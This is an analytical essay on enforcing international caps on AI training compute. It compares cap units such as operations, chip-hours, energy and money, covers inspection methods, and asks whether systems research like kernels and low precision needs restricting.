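A cluster can be large enough to exceed a limit of 10^24 FLOP but far too small for satellites to detect. About 80 H100s could reach the limit in a year in BF16 at 40% utilization. Scher and colleagues think that sites with 10,000 chips are relatively easy to find, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Governments would have to rely on sales records, registration and whistleblowers. These methods track chips instead of electricity, so more efficient software does not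 weaken them directly, though it makes each missing chip matter more.

Records of frontier AI chips have large gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million such chips to the companies that own them. Its catalogue of facilities, however, covers only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as violations take less computing, finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to become infeasible. They expect control inside monitored facilities to remain feasible for longer, because inspectors there monitor every chip individually.

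### From chip-hours to operations

In monitored facilities, inspectors know much more about each run. Before starting a run above 10^22 FLOP, a developer must hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the operations, and inspectors representing the United States and China must approve the run in writing. They can calculate the nominal operations from the model and the data, so a faster kernel does not affect the count. But they also have to make sure that the chips did not train something else in the remaining time.

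Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose to check this through what they call compute accounting. Inspectors record how many hours the chips were active and compare the total with the hours that the declared work should have taken:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilization)

If nearly all the hours are accounted for, too few are left for a large undeclared run. Choosing the utilization is the hard part. Baker and colleagues write that there is no simple way to deduce a chip's rate of computation, and that utilization can range from below 1% to around 90%.

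For example, 1,000 H100s that are active for 30 days use 720,000 chip-hours. Suppose the operator declares 10^24 operations of permitted work in BF16, and the inspectors assume 40% utilization. By their formula, this work takes 702,000 hours, nearly all of the total. If better kernels have raised the true utilization to 60%, the work took only 468,000 hours, but the inspectors would still attribute 702,000 to it. The operator could use the other 234,000 hours to perform 5 × 10^23 operations, half the main ban's limit, without the inspectors seeing it in the accounts.

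The same problem arises if inspectors estimate the size of a single run from its chip-hours. The next table compares three ways they could convert chip-hours to FLOP to enforce a cap of 10^24 FLOP for runs on H100s. The last three columns give the largest run that would pass, in units of 10^24 FLOP, for developers with different software.

| Inspectors assume | H100-hours allowed | True rate: BF16 at 40% | True rate: BF16 at 60% | True rate: FP8 at 60% |
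|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 at 40% | 702,000 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| FP8 at 60% | 234,000 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| FP8 at full peak | 140,000 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

An assumption of 40% utilization in BF16 is accurate for the developer in the base case, but it becomes outdated as software improves. A developer who reaches 60% utilization in FP8 could train with three times the permitted operations, because the inspectors would in effect be enforcing a cap of 702,000 H100-hours.

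They could update the assumption regularly. Baker and colleagues suggest basing it on the best utilization known for similar work and hardware, or on theoretical models, but expect significant error either way. Published figures may be lower than what the best private software achieves, which would make the operation count too low. The assumption can also be too high. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* reports that training on a collection of NVIDIA's own large clusters averaged about 20% utilization over two weeks, so assuming 40% would have doubled the count.

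Comparing the hardware estimate with one based on the model and its data could expose an outdated assumption. Erben and colleagues recommend this comparison for the European Union, but they treat the two figures as implausibly far apart only when they differ by more than a factor of ten, so the check would miss the threefold error in the table. A tighter tolerance would catch it but could lead to false accusations, because honest estimates can differ by a factor of two.

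Using the chip's full peak rate in its fastest format avoids the problem of outdated assumptions, as it does when a regulator sets a chip-hour cap. Better software still lets a developer do more within the allowed hours, but the actual total never exceeds 10^24 operations, apart from small gains from methods such as Strassen's.

Enforcing an operation cap through hardware greatly overcounts operations. A run in BF16 at 40% utilization would be counted as five times its actual operations on an H100, ten times on a GB200 and fifteen times on a GB300. Reflection's Beam model, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations on GB300s, would have counted as roughly 10^26.

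In compute accounting, assuming too high a throughput per chip can make an honest operator look suspicious. If inspectors applied the full FP8 peak to the 1,000-chip example, the declared work would account for only 140,000 of the 720,000 chip-hours. Baker and colleagues would therefore assume the best utilization achievable in practice instead of the theoretical maximum, and they suggest that inspectors help operators reach it, perhaps with compensation. This help would transfer technology between countries, including the kind of software that erodes hardware caps, but they think the gains would be limited because 50% utilization is already common in training.

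### From power to operations

Inspectors could also estimate operations from electricity use. Baker and colleagues describe multiplying a chip's power draw by its energy efficiency at each moment and adding up the results over time. The efficiency depends on the number format, how much data the chip moves, and the chip's temperature and clock speed. Weather can also matter, since Meta saw training speed vary by 1–2% with the time of day while training Llama 3.

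The same power reading can come from several kinds of work, such as training in FP8 or in BF16, each with a different number of operations. If inspectors keep using an old figure for operations per joule, the operation cap becomes an energy cap.

A power measurement also reflects executed operations, while developers usually declare nominal ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a run declared at 10^25 FLOP in which the chips executed 1.5 × 10^25 because of recomputation. That is on the high side, since repeating the whole forward pass once would add only a third. But even a third would leave a quarter of the executed operations unexplained if inspectors assumed no recomputation. Inspectors could instead limit recomputation, but this would make training less efficient.

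As under an energy cap, a facility-wide meter also measures cooling and other equipment. Measuring each chip gives a better estimate but may require server changes and thousands of sensors.

### Counting operations directly

Inspectors can avoid these conversions by rerunning part of the declared work. The developer supplies its code, data and saved results, and the inspectors repeat a sample on chips they trust and check that the results match. They can then calculate the number of operations from the model's mathematics or measure it during the rerun. The speed of the developer's chips doesn't affect this count. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, of the four proposals with numerical thresholds, only the one by Scher and colleagues includes such reruns. Aguirre's plan relies on cryptographic proofs of training instead.

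Reruns cover only declared work, so inspectors still have to account for the remaining chip time. A complete record of what entered and left the data centre would help them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes placing a device on every link to the outside world to record the traffic. A secure cluster could later check the recorded data without showing it to the inspectors. The device itself doesn't count operations or chip time.

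Meters on the chips could cover undeclared work too, but different meters count different things. Enskat and Wiesner point out that the "GPU utilization" figure in monitoring software measures active time. NVIDIA's engineers describe a better measure in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*. NVIDIA's chips already record the share of clock cycles in which the matrix circuits are busy. Multiplying this share by the ratio of the current clock speed to the maximum gives an estimate of utilization.

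In controlled tests, the estimate came within two percentage points of the true figure, after a correction for the zeros that chips add to pad matrices of awkward sizes. It also exposed errors in software reports. For one training job on 288 GPUs, the software reported 54% utilization while the chips' counters showed 26%, because the software had miscounted the model's operations.

The counter measures how long a circuit is busy, and its reading is the same whether the numbers have 16 bits or 4. It would tell inspectors how busy the chips were, but they would still have to know the format to calculate the number of operations. If they assumed BF16, a developer could double the permitted run by switching to FP8. NVIDIA's profiling tools can count operations separately for each format, but they slow down the program they measure, so they suit a short rerun better than months of monitoring.

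*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes a tamper-resistant meter that would add up a run's operations across many chips. Each chip's meter keeps a list of the chips whose results could have influenced its data, with an operation count for each. When a chip sends data, it also sends its list, and the receiving meter adds any new chips to its own list and keeps the higher count for chips on both. The sum of the counts is the total number of operations that could have contributed to the result.

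Listing each chip's operations separately prevents double counting. Suppose one chip does 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second chip, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip kept only a running total, the first chip would add the 3,000 it receives to its own 2,000 and report 5,000. With the list, it reports 3,000. A list for a million chips would take up only about 30 megabytes.

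Whether this meter counts operations depends on how it measures each chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest using performance counters, the code of the kernels the chip runs, or power. Reading the kernels could give a count of executed operations in the format used. Power would again have to be converted into operations. They also mention that a simpler system could measure total clock cycles, but cycles measure time, and a better kernel performs more operations per cycle.

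Other sensors identify the kind of work a chip is doing. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) measured the current drawn by one NVIDIA H200 for 23.4 hours. A detector trained only on idling and inference flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. In continuous monitoring, it detected all 188 episodes of undeclared training, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But the test used a model with only 168 million weights, and the method depends on complete and honest recordings of the permitted work.

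*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) studies a similar test for a whole facility, using a mathematical model of its power draw. Training repeats the same step many times, so the power draw has a regular rhythm that is absent when the facility runs finished models.

Neither test counts operations, but inspectors need a count only where the rules allow training up to a limit, as the draft does between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Where all training is forbidden, a faster kernel might speed up the rhythm, but the chips would still be training.

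| Method | What it measures | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning declared work | Operations, for declared work only | Rated medium for feasibility as part of compute accounting |
| Matrix-circuit counter | Busy time | In use at NVIDIA, for managing efficiency |
| Clock-cycle meter | Time | Proposal |
| Tamper-resistant tally | Operations, if it reads the kernels | Proposal |
| Supply-current sensor | Kind of work | Test on one chip |
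| Facility power test | Whether training is under way | Mathematical model |

NVIDIA's counter is the most mature of the meters, but its designers meant it to help owners find waste, whereas an inspector would need protection against an owner who alters the readings. Baker and colleagues warn that many verification technologies still need to be built or stress-tested, and Scher and colleagues call the research "nascent".

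New hardware would also take years to spread. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in meters would displace older ones in frontier development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work. That includes one to four years to add the meters to all leading designs, and 2.7 to 3.9 years for the previous generation to stop being useful at the frontier. Under a cap as low as 10^24 FLOP, the wait could be longer, because developers can reach that limit with old chips long after those chips have fallen behind the frontier. Fitting meters to existing chips would be faster. Scher and colleagues think it could take one to two years once the technology exists and governments are tracking the chips, but they expect developing the technology to take another two to five years.

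Until then, the draft offers cruder controls. Its technical body may restrict how fast monitored chips run or which number formats they use. Disabling FP8 and FP4 would prevent lower precision from making a conversion out of date, and capping the operations a chip actually performs each second would prevent higher utilization from doing so. If inspectors still cannot tell what the chips are doing, the draft requires the owner to switch them off.

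## Whether the unit settles if systems research needs restricting

Governments that cap training could also restrict research that makes training faster. Such restrictions would have a cost, since better kernels and compilers also make existing models cheaper to run, and even the agreement by Scher and colleagues lets people keep using those models. Stating the cap in operations seems to make the restrictions unnecessary. That conclusion rests on four premises:

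1. The count of operations does not depend on the software.
2. Inspectors enforce the cap by that count.
3. The danger depends on the size of the largest run, not on how fast or cheap runs are or how many there are.
4. Systems work does not raise the capability that each operation yields.

If all four hold, a better kernel can't lead to a model that the cap was meant to prevent.

### Counting and enforcement

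When a training cap counts nominal operations, the count does not depend on the software. Under a cap on executed operations, a developer could enlarge its run by up to a third by ending recomputation, and somewhat more by using methods such as Strassen's. Regulators can prevent this by rewording the cap to count nominal operations, so they do not need to restrict systems research for this reason.

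Enforcement is a bigger problem. Inspectors often have to infer operations from chip time or power, so a run can exceed the cap undetected if software improves while their assumptions stay the same. But they can address this without a ban on research, by rerunning declared work or by assuming that every chip runs at its peak rate.

Distributed training, which spreads one run over many separate sites, is harder to deal with. Research on it aims to reduce the time that chips lose to the slow links between sites. Under the draft agreement's assumptions, 100 clusters of 16 H100s would reach 10^24 operations in about a week if they lost no time at all. The operation cap would forbid that run, but inspectors would have to find it among small clusters that the draft leaves unmonitored.

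*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) suggests that governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering their permitted size or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. A lower size limit would require more intrusive inspections, however, and competent developers might disguise their traffic. Distributed training would also weaken a control inside monitored facilities. The draft lets inspectors slow the links between chips there so that the chips can run finished models but not train new ones. An operation cap may therefore need restrictions on distributed training research, even though that research does not change the count of operations.

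### Cheaper and more numerous runs

Better kernels make a run at the limit cheaper, so more groups can afford one. With H100s at $2 an hour, a run of 10^24 operations costs about $1.4 million at 40% utilization in BF16 and about $470,000 at 60% in FP8. If every run below the limit is harmless, it doesn't matter how many groups can afford one. MIRI chose 10^24 hoping that no run below it would produce superintelligence, but calls this a gamble.

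Lower costs also make illegal runs easier. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* warns of an overhang, the gap between the capabilities a cap allows and what developers could reach without it. As the overhang grows, more groups can afford to break the cap, and each has more to gain from doing so. Progress may also jump if the government lifts the cap. Systems work adds to the overhang whatever the cap's unit. Over the long run it adds less than better chips and algorithms do, because utilization can rise only so far and precision can be lowered only so far.

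The size of a training run also does not determine how people will use the finished model. They can let it use more computation when it runs, or they can fine-tune it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute. Barnett says a model that needed 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train can run on a cluster of only a few. Faster kernels reduce the chip time needed for running and fine-tuning. If a dangerous model already existed, governments would have to control the chips that could run it, and better kernels would make this harder under any training cap.

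The premise about the largest run is therefore most likely to hold before anyone has trained a dangerous model. It also depends on other rules to stop developers from finding better algorithms through the extra experiments that faster software allows.

### Kernels and new model designs

A kernel that does the same calculation faster doesn't change capability per operation. But kernels also determine which new designs run fast enough to use, and some of those designs need fewer operations.

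In attention, for example, each token compares its query with the keys of other tokens. *MEROS* (2026), a paper on image models, calculates that an efficient kernel can use each key it loads for 256 queries, and so performs 256 operations for every byte it fetches from memory. If every query chose its own keys, the kernel would perform only one operation per byte. A chip that needs about 206 operations per byte to reach its peak rate would then run at about 0.5% of that rate, unless it could reuse data from its cache. A design that let each query choose its own keys would therefore have to skip more than 99.5% of the comparisons to match ordinary attention's speed.

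Many designs that save operations therefore save no time. In the *MEROS* tests on large images, ten of eleven approximate methods were slower than FlashAttention-2, which calculates attention exactly. *The Kernel Reality Check* (2026) reports a similar result for linear attention. The operations in these designs grow in proportion to the length of a passage instead of its square. FlashAttention still matched or beat the best of them in training time and memory, even though it does more operations on long passages.

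A suitable kernel can turn saved operations into saved time:

- *Simplified Sparse Attention via Gist Tokens* (2026) describes a model in which later tokens look mainly at summary tokens scattered through the text. An ordinary sparse kernel skips only blocks of the attention table that are completely empty, and almost every block could contain a summary. Reordering the keys grouped the summaries together, so the kernel could skip the other blocks without changing the result.
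- *Coarse Semantic Blocks for Efficient Training-Free Sparse Attention* (2026) timed two kernels on the same selection of tokens while running a finished model. One took about 21 milliseconds and the other 245.
- *Elastic Threshold Attention* (2026) introduces a design that learns which tokens to ignore. Its developers wrote a custom kernel so that they could train it without storing the full attention table.

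Better compilers could make such designs easier to try by saving researchers from writing a new kernel for each idea. *AdaSplash-2* (2026) notes that compilers can already merge simple chains of operations, but that attention usually needs custom work.

Regulators could respond by restricting new designs instead of kernels. Under MIRI's proposal, inspectors would probably check monitored runs against a whitelist of algorithms that existed before the agreement. A new design would then be illegal however good its kernel was, and a faster kernel for an old design would do no harm. But the whitelist could include old designs that nobody could run efficiently at the time, and a later kernel might make one of them practical. Limiting the list to designs already used in large runs would mostly prevent this, though the list still would not cover runs below 10^22 FLOP, which the proposal leaves unmonitored.

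An operation cap would also make these designs more attractive. A developer at the limit can't train a larger model with a faster kernel, but it can with a design that needs half the operations, even if that design takes just as long to run. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) models a related system in which companies trade permits for operations, and shows that a rational company would use fewer operations than it would otherwise. An operation cap may therefore shift effort from faster kernels to more efficient algorithms, which weaken the cap more.

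### What Article VIII restricts

The agreement by Scher and colleagues combines its operation cap with restrictions on research. Article VIII covers four kinds of work:

- training methods for general-purpose AI that would significantly raise capabilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically reduce the computational resources required"
- distributed training that could produce superintelligence outside monitored facilities, and training methods designed to evade the operation thresholds
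- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, stays legal if it does not advance general capabilities. MIRI's *Summary* divides restricted research into controlled research, which the agreement's technical body would monitor and review, and prohibited research. The technical body could update these categories.

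Article VIII does not mention kernels or compilers, so whether it covers them depends on the meaning of "computational resources". If the phrase means operations, a kernel that runs the same operations faster does not reduce them and remains legal. If it means chip-hours or money, a kernel that doubled training speed would halve the resources needed for a training run and probably count as restricted. The word "dramatically" would exclude most individual improvements from the restriction, but fourteen successive speedups of 5% would also roughly double training speed.

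The draft's notes on the article support both readings. They say the ban must cover "all research that might make AIs more efficient to train", which would include kernels. But they give the ban's purpose as preventing capabilities from advancing while training operations stay constant, and a faster kernel for an existing model doesn't cause such an advance. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, supports the broad reading. It names FlashAttention as an example of the algorithmic progress that governments should prevent, though it describes its proposals as first-draft ideas.

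The broad reading would have serious drawbacks. The draft forbids governments and their citizens to fund, teach or publish banned research, so a ban on kernel research could stop the release of free software that makes existing models cheaper to run. The broad reading would also make small engineering differences a matter for international inspectors.

Barnett thinks governments would need some research restrictions to restrain AI for more than a few months, ideally limited to work that raises general capabilities. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) leaves open which research to prohibit and examines 28 ways to support or verify compliance. One is to have an AI system screen a company's code for new training algorithms. Such a system would need a clear rule for performance engineering. The draft could provide that rule by defining "computational resources" as nominal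 operations and keeping its separate restriction on distributed training.

### Whether a hardware or budget cap requires restrictions

Under a hardware cap, better kernels and lower precision allow larger training runs. But restricting research on them may achieve little, because much of the best software is already public. A developer at 40% utilization could still copy published methods that reached 55%, so a regulator would need to account for that gain even if all new research stopped.

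The gains are also small compared with those from algorithms. On H100s, a developer who starts at 40% utilization in BF16 can gain at most a factor of 5 from utilization and precision together. At the rates Barnett cites, 3 to 60 times a year, better algorithms would match that gain in about 5 to 18 months. On GB300s, where the maximum gain is a factor of 15, they would take about 8 months to two and a half years.

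If a government leaves research on algorithms free, restricting kernels therefore delays the weakening of a hardware cap only once, by a limited amount. If the government stops algorithmic progress, gains from systems software matter more, but it can plan for them because they have a ceiling.

Restrictions would do even less for budget caps, because better and cheaper chips would keep eroding them even if all work on kernels ended.

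A ban on kernel research would also be hard to enforce. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of fewer than 8 H100s, and clusters that small are enough for about half of the past innovations Barnett studied. The original FlashAttention experiments used hardware equivalent to fewer than three H100s. AI systems now do some of this work, and they are easier to copy and hide than human researchers.

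### How caps affect the research itself

A cap can slow research as well as training. Barnett also tested which of the 36 pretraining innovations in his catalogue researchers could have developed under two kinds of cap. For each innovation, he estimated the total operations in the original experiments and the combined speed of the chips that ran them. He found that a cap at the number of operations used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, would have blocked about half of the innovations, as would a cap of 8 H100s.

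The two caps would have blocked different kinds of research. Barnett divides systems work into two categories, one for methods that make each training step more efficient, such as FlashAttention and FP8, and one for ways to divide a run among many chips. The table counts the innovations in his list, taking GPT-2's total as about 2 × 10^21 FLOP.

| | Systems innovations | Other innovations |
|---|---|---|
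| All | 16 | 20 |
| Blocked by a cap at GPT-2's operations | 3 | 12 |
| With known hardware | 15 | 8 |
| Of those, blocked by a cap of 8 H100s | 10 | 0 |

An operation cap barely slows systems research because much of that research needs almost no training. Of the nine innovations that took negligible operations to develop, eight were systems work. Some of these eight still needed a lot of hardware. For example, PTD-P, which combines several kinds of parallelism, ran on chips with the capacity of about 485 H100s. The operation cap would have blocked three systems innovations. Two of them were low-precision methods, which change the results slightly, so testing them requires real training.

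A hardware cap slows systems research, because engineers need many chips to test whether a way of dividing work among them is effective. But it also gives developers a reason to do this research, since each gain erodes the cap by allowing a larger training run. An operation cap barely affects this research and is not eroded by it.

The zero in the table overstates how selective a hardware cap would be. Barnett could not determine the hardware used for 13 innovations, 12 of them outside systems work. Nine of those 12 used so many operations that 8 H100s at 40% utilization would have needed about eight months or longer to run them, so a hardware cap would have delayed them too.

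The caps in the study are also much tighter than those in most proposals. A hardware cap of 1,000 H100s would have blocked none of the 23 innovations with known hardware, and *A Narrow Path* would allow about 10,000. Barnett's operation cap covers all of a researcher's work over a period, whereas the main treaty proposals limit single runs and would restrict experiments less. Researchers could adapt by using fewer chips for longer or by stopping unpromising experiments sooner.

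Future innovations may need more resources. Barnett found that the hardware used to develop an innovation grew about 2.1-fold a year, and the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that took negligible operations. If these trends continued, a typical innovation in 2028 would use about 1,000 H100s, and a typical innovation that took more than negligible operations would use about 10^24 operations. Caps at those levels could then slow research considerably, though Barnett expects governments would also need other measures, such as legal limits on the research itself.

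### Alternatives to restricting research

A regulator can keep systems research from eroding a hardware cap by setting it as if every chip ran at its full peak rate in its fastest format. This builds in a margin, whose size depends on how much room for improvement is left. It is a factor of 5 for the base case on H100s, but only 1.7 for a developer who already reaches 60% utilization in FP8. The regulator would have to recalculate the margin whenever a new chip or number format appeared.

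A regulator can lower the cap each year to offset expected gains. An energy cap would have to fall by about 29% a year to cancel a 40% yearly improvement in chips, and a spending cap by about a third to cancel Epoch AI's estimate of 49% yearly growth in performance per dollar. But the regulator may misjudge the rate. Barnett cites an older estimate of about 30% a year. If a regulator had lowered a spending cap based on that figure and the true rate was 49%, the largest permitted run would have roughly doubled in five years.

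Regular reviews could correct such errors. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest adjusting a threshold whenever a model reaches a given test score with less computation than the previous best model, and adding a large safety margin because the tests are imprecise. For a hardware cap, inspectors could track the best utilization instead. Reviews have to be quick, since a new kernel can spread within days. According to MIRI, the draft agreement would let the head of the technical body change key thresholds in an emergency for up to 30 days without approval from the agreement's governing council. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* suggests setting a path for restrictions in advance and following it unless officials override it.

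Caps on chips or computing capacity need a time limit in any case. Sixteen H100s at full utilization in FP8 would take a year to reach 10^24 operations, so a limit of less than a year would keep any run on them below that total. With chips that run FP4 at four times their 16-bit speed, the limit would have to be under six months. It would have to cover all the training behind a set of weights, and inspectors would find it hard to enforce on clusters they do not monitor.

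Scher and colleagues' draft would limit chips' speed and number formats, mainly to help inspectors tell different kinds of work apart, but these limits would also reduce erosion of the cap. If a GB300 could use only 16-bit formats, the maximum gain from software would fall from a factor of 15 to 2.5. Limiting the operations it actually performs each second would remove the remaining gain. These limits would also make finished models slower or more expensive to run. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only two limit speed or precision, and both come from MIRI.

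### The units compared

The table leaves out better algorithms, which weaken a cap set in any unit. Its figures for software gains use a baseline of 40% utilization in BF16, and rules on computing capacity are assumed to rate chips by their BF16 speed.

| Unit | What erodes the cap | How far | How inspectors check it | How to repair it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal operations | Nothing in systems work | Not at all | Model and data, with reruns of declared work | Fix the counting rules in the text |
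| Executed operations | Ending recomputation; avoiding multiplications | Up to a third from recomputation; up to 14% from one round of Strassen's method | Reruns; meters on chips, mostly still proposals | Count nominal operations instead |
| Number of chips | Longer runs, newer chips, kernels, lower precision | No limit | Sales records, inspections, satellites | Rate chips by capacity and add a time limit |
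| Computing capacity | Longer runs, kernels, lower precision | No limit without a time limit; otherwise 5× on H100s and 15× on GB300s | Chip counts and rated speeds | Add a time limit and a margin |
| Chip-hours | Newer chips, kernels, lower precision | 5× on H100s; no fixed limit as chips improve | Chip counts and activity logs | Switch to H100-equivalent-hours |
| H100-equivalent-hours | Kernels, lower precision | 5× on H100s; 15× on GB300s | Chip counts, rated speeds and activity logs | Add a margin, or limit precision and speed |
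| Energy | Newer chips, lower precision, kernels, better cooling | About 1.4× a year from chips; about 7,000× at the estimated physical limit | Electricity meters | Lower the cap by about 29% a year |
| Money | Cheaper chips, kernels, lower precision, falling rents | About 1.5× a year from chips since 2023 | Company accounts and market prices | Lower the cap by about a third a year and name a price index |
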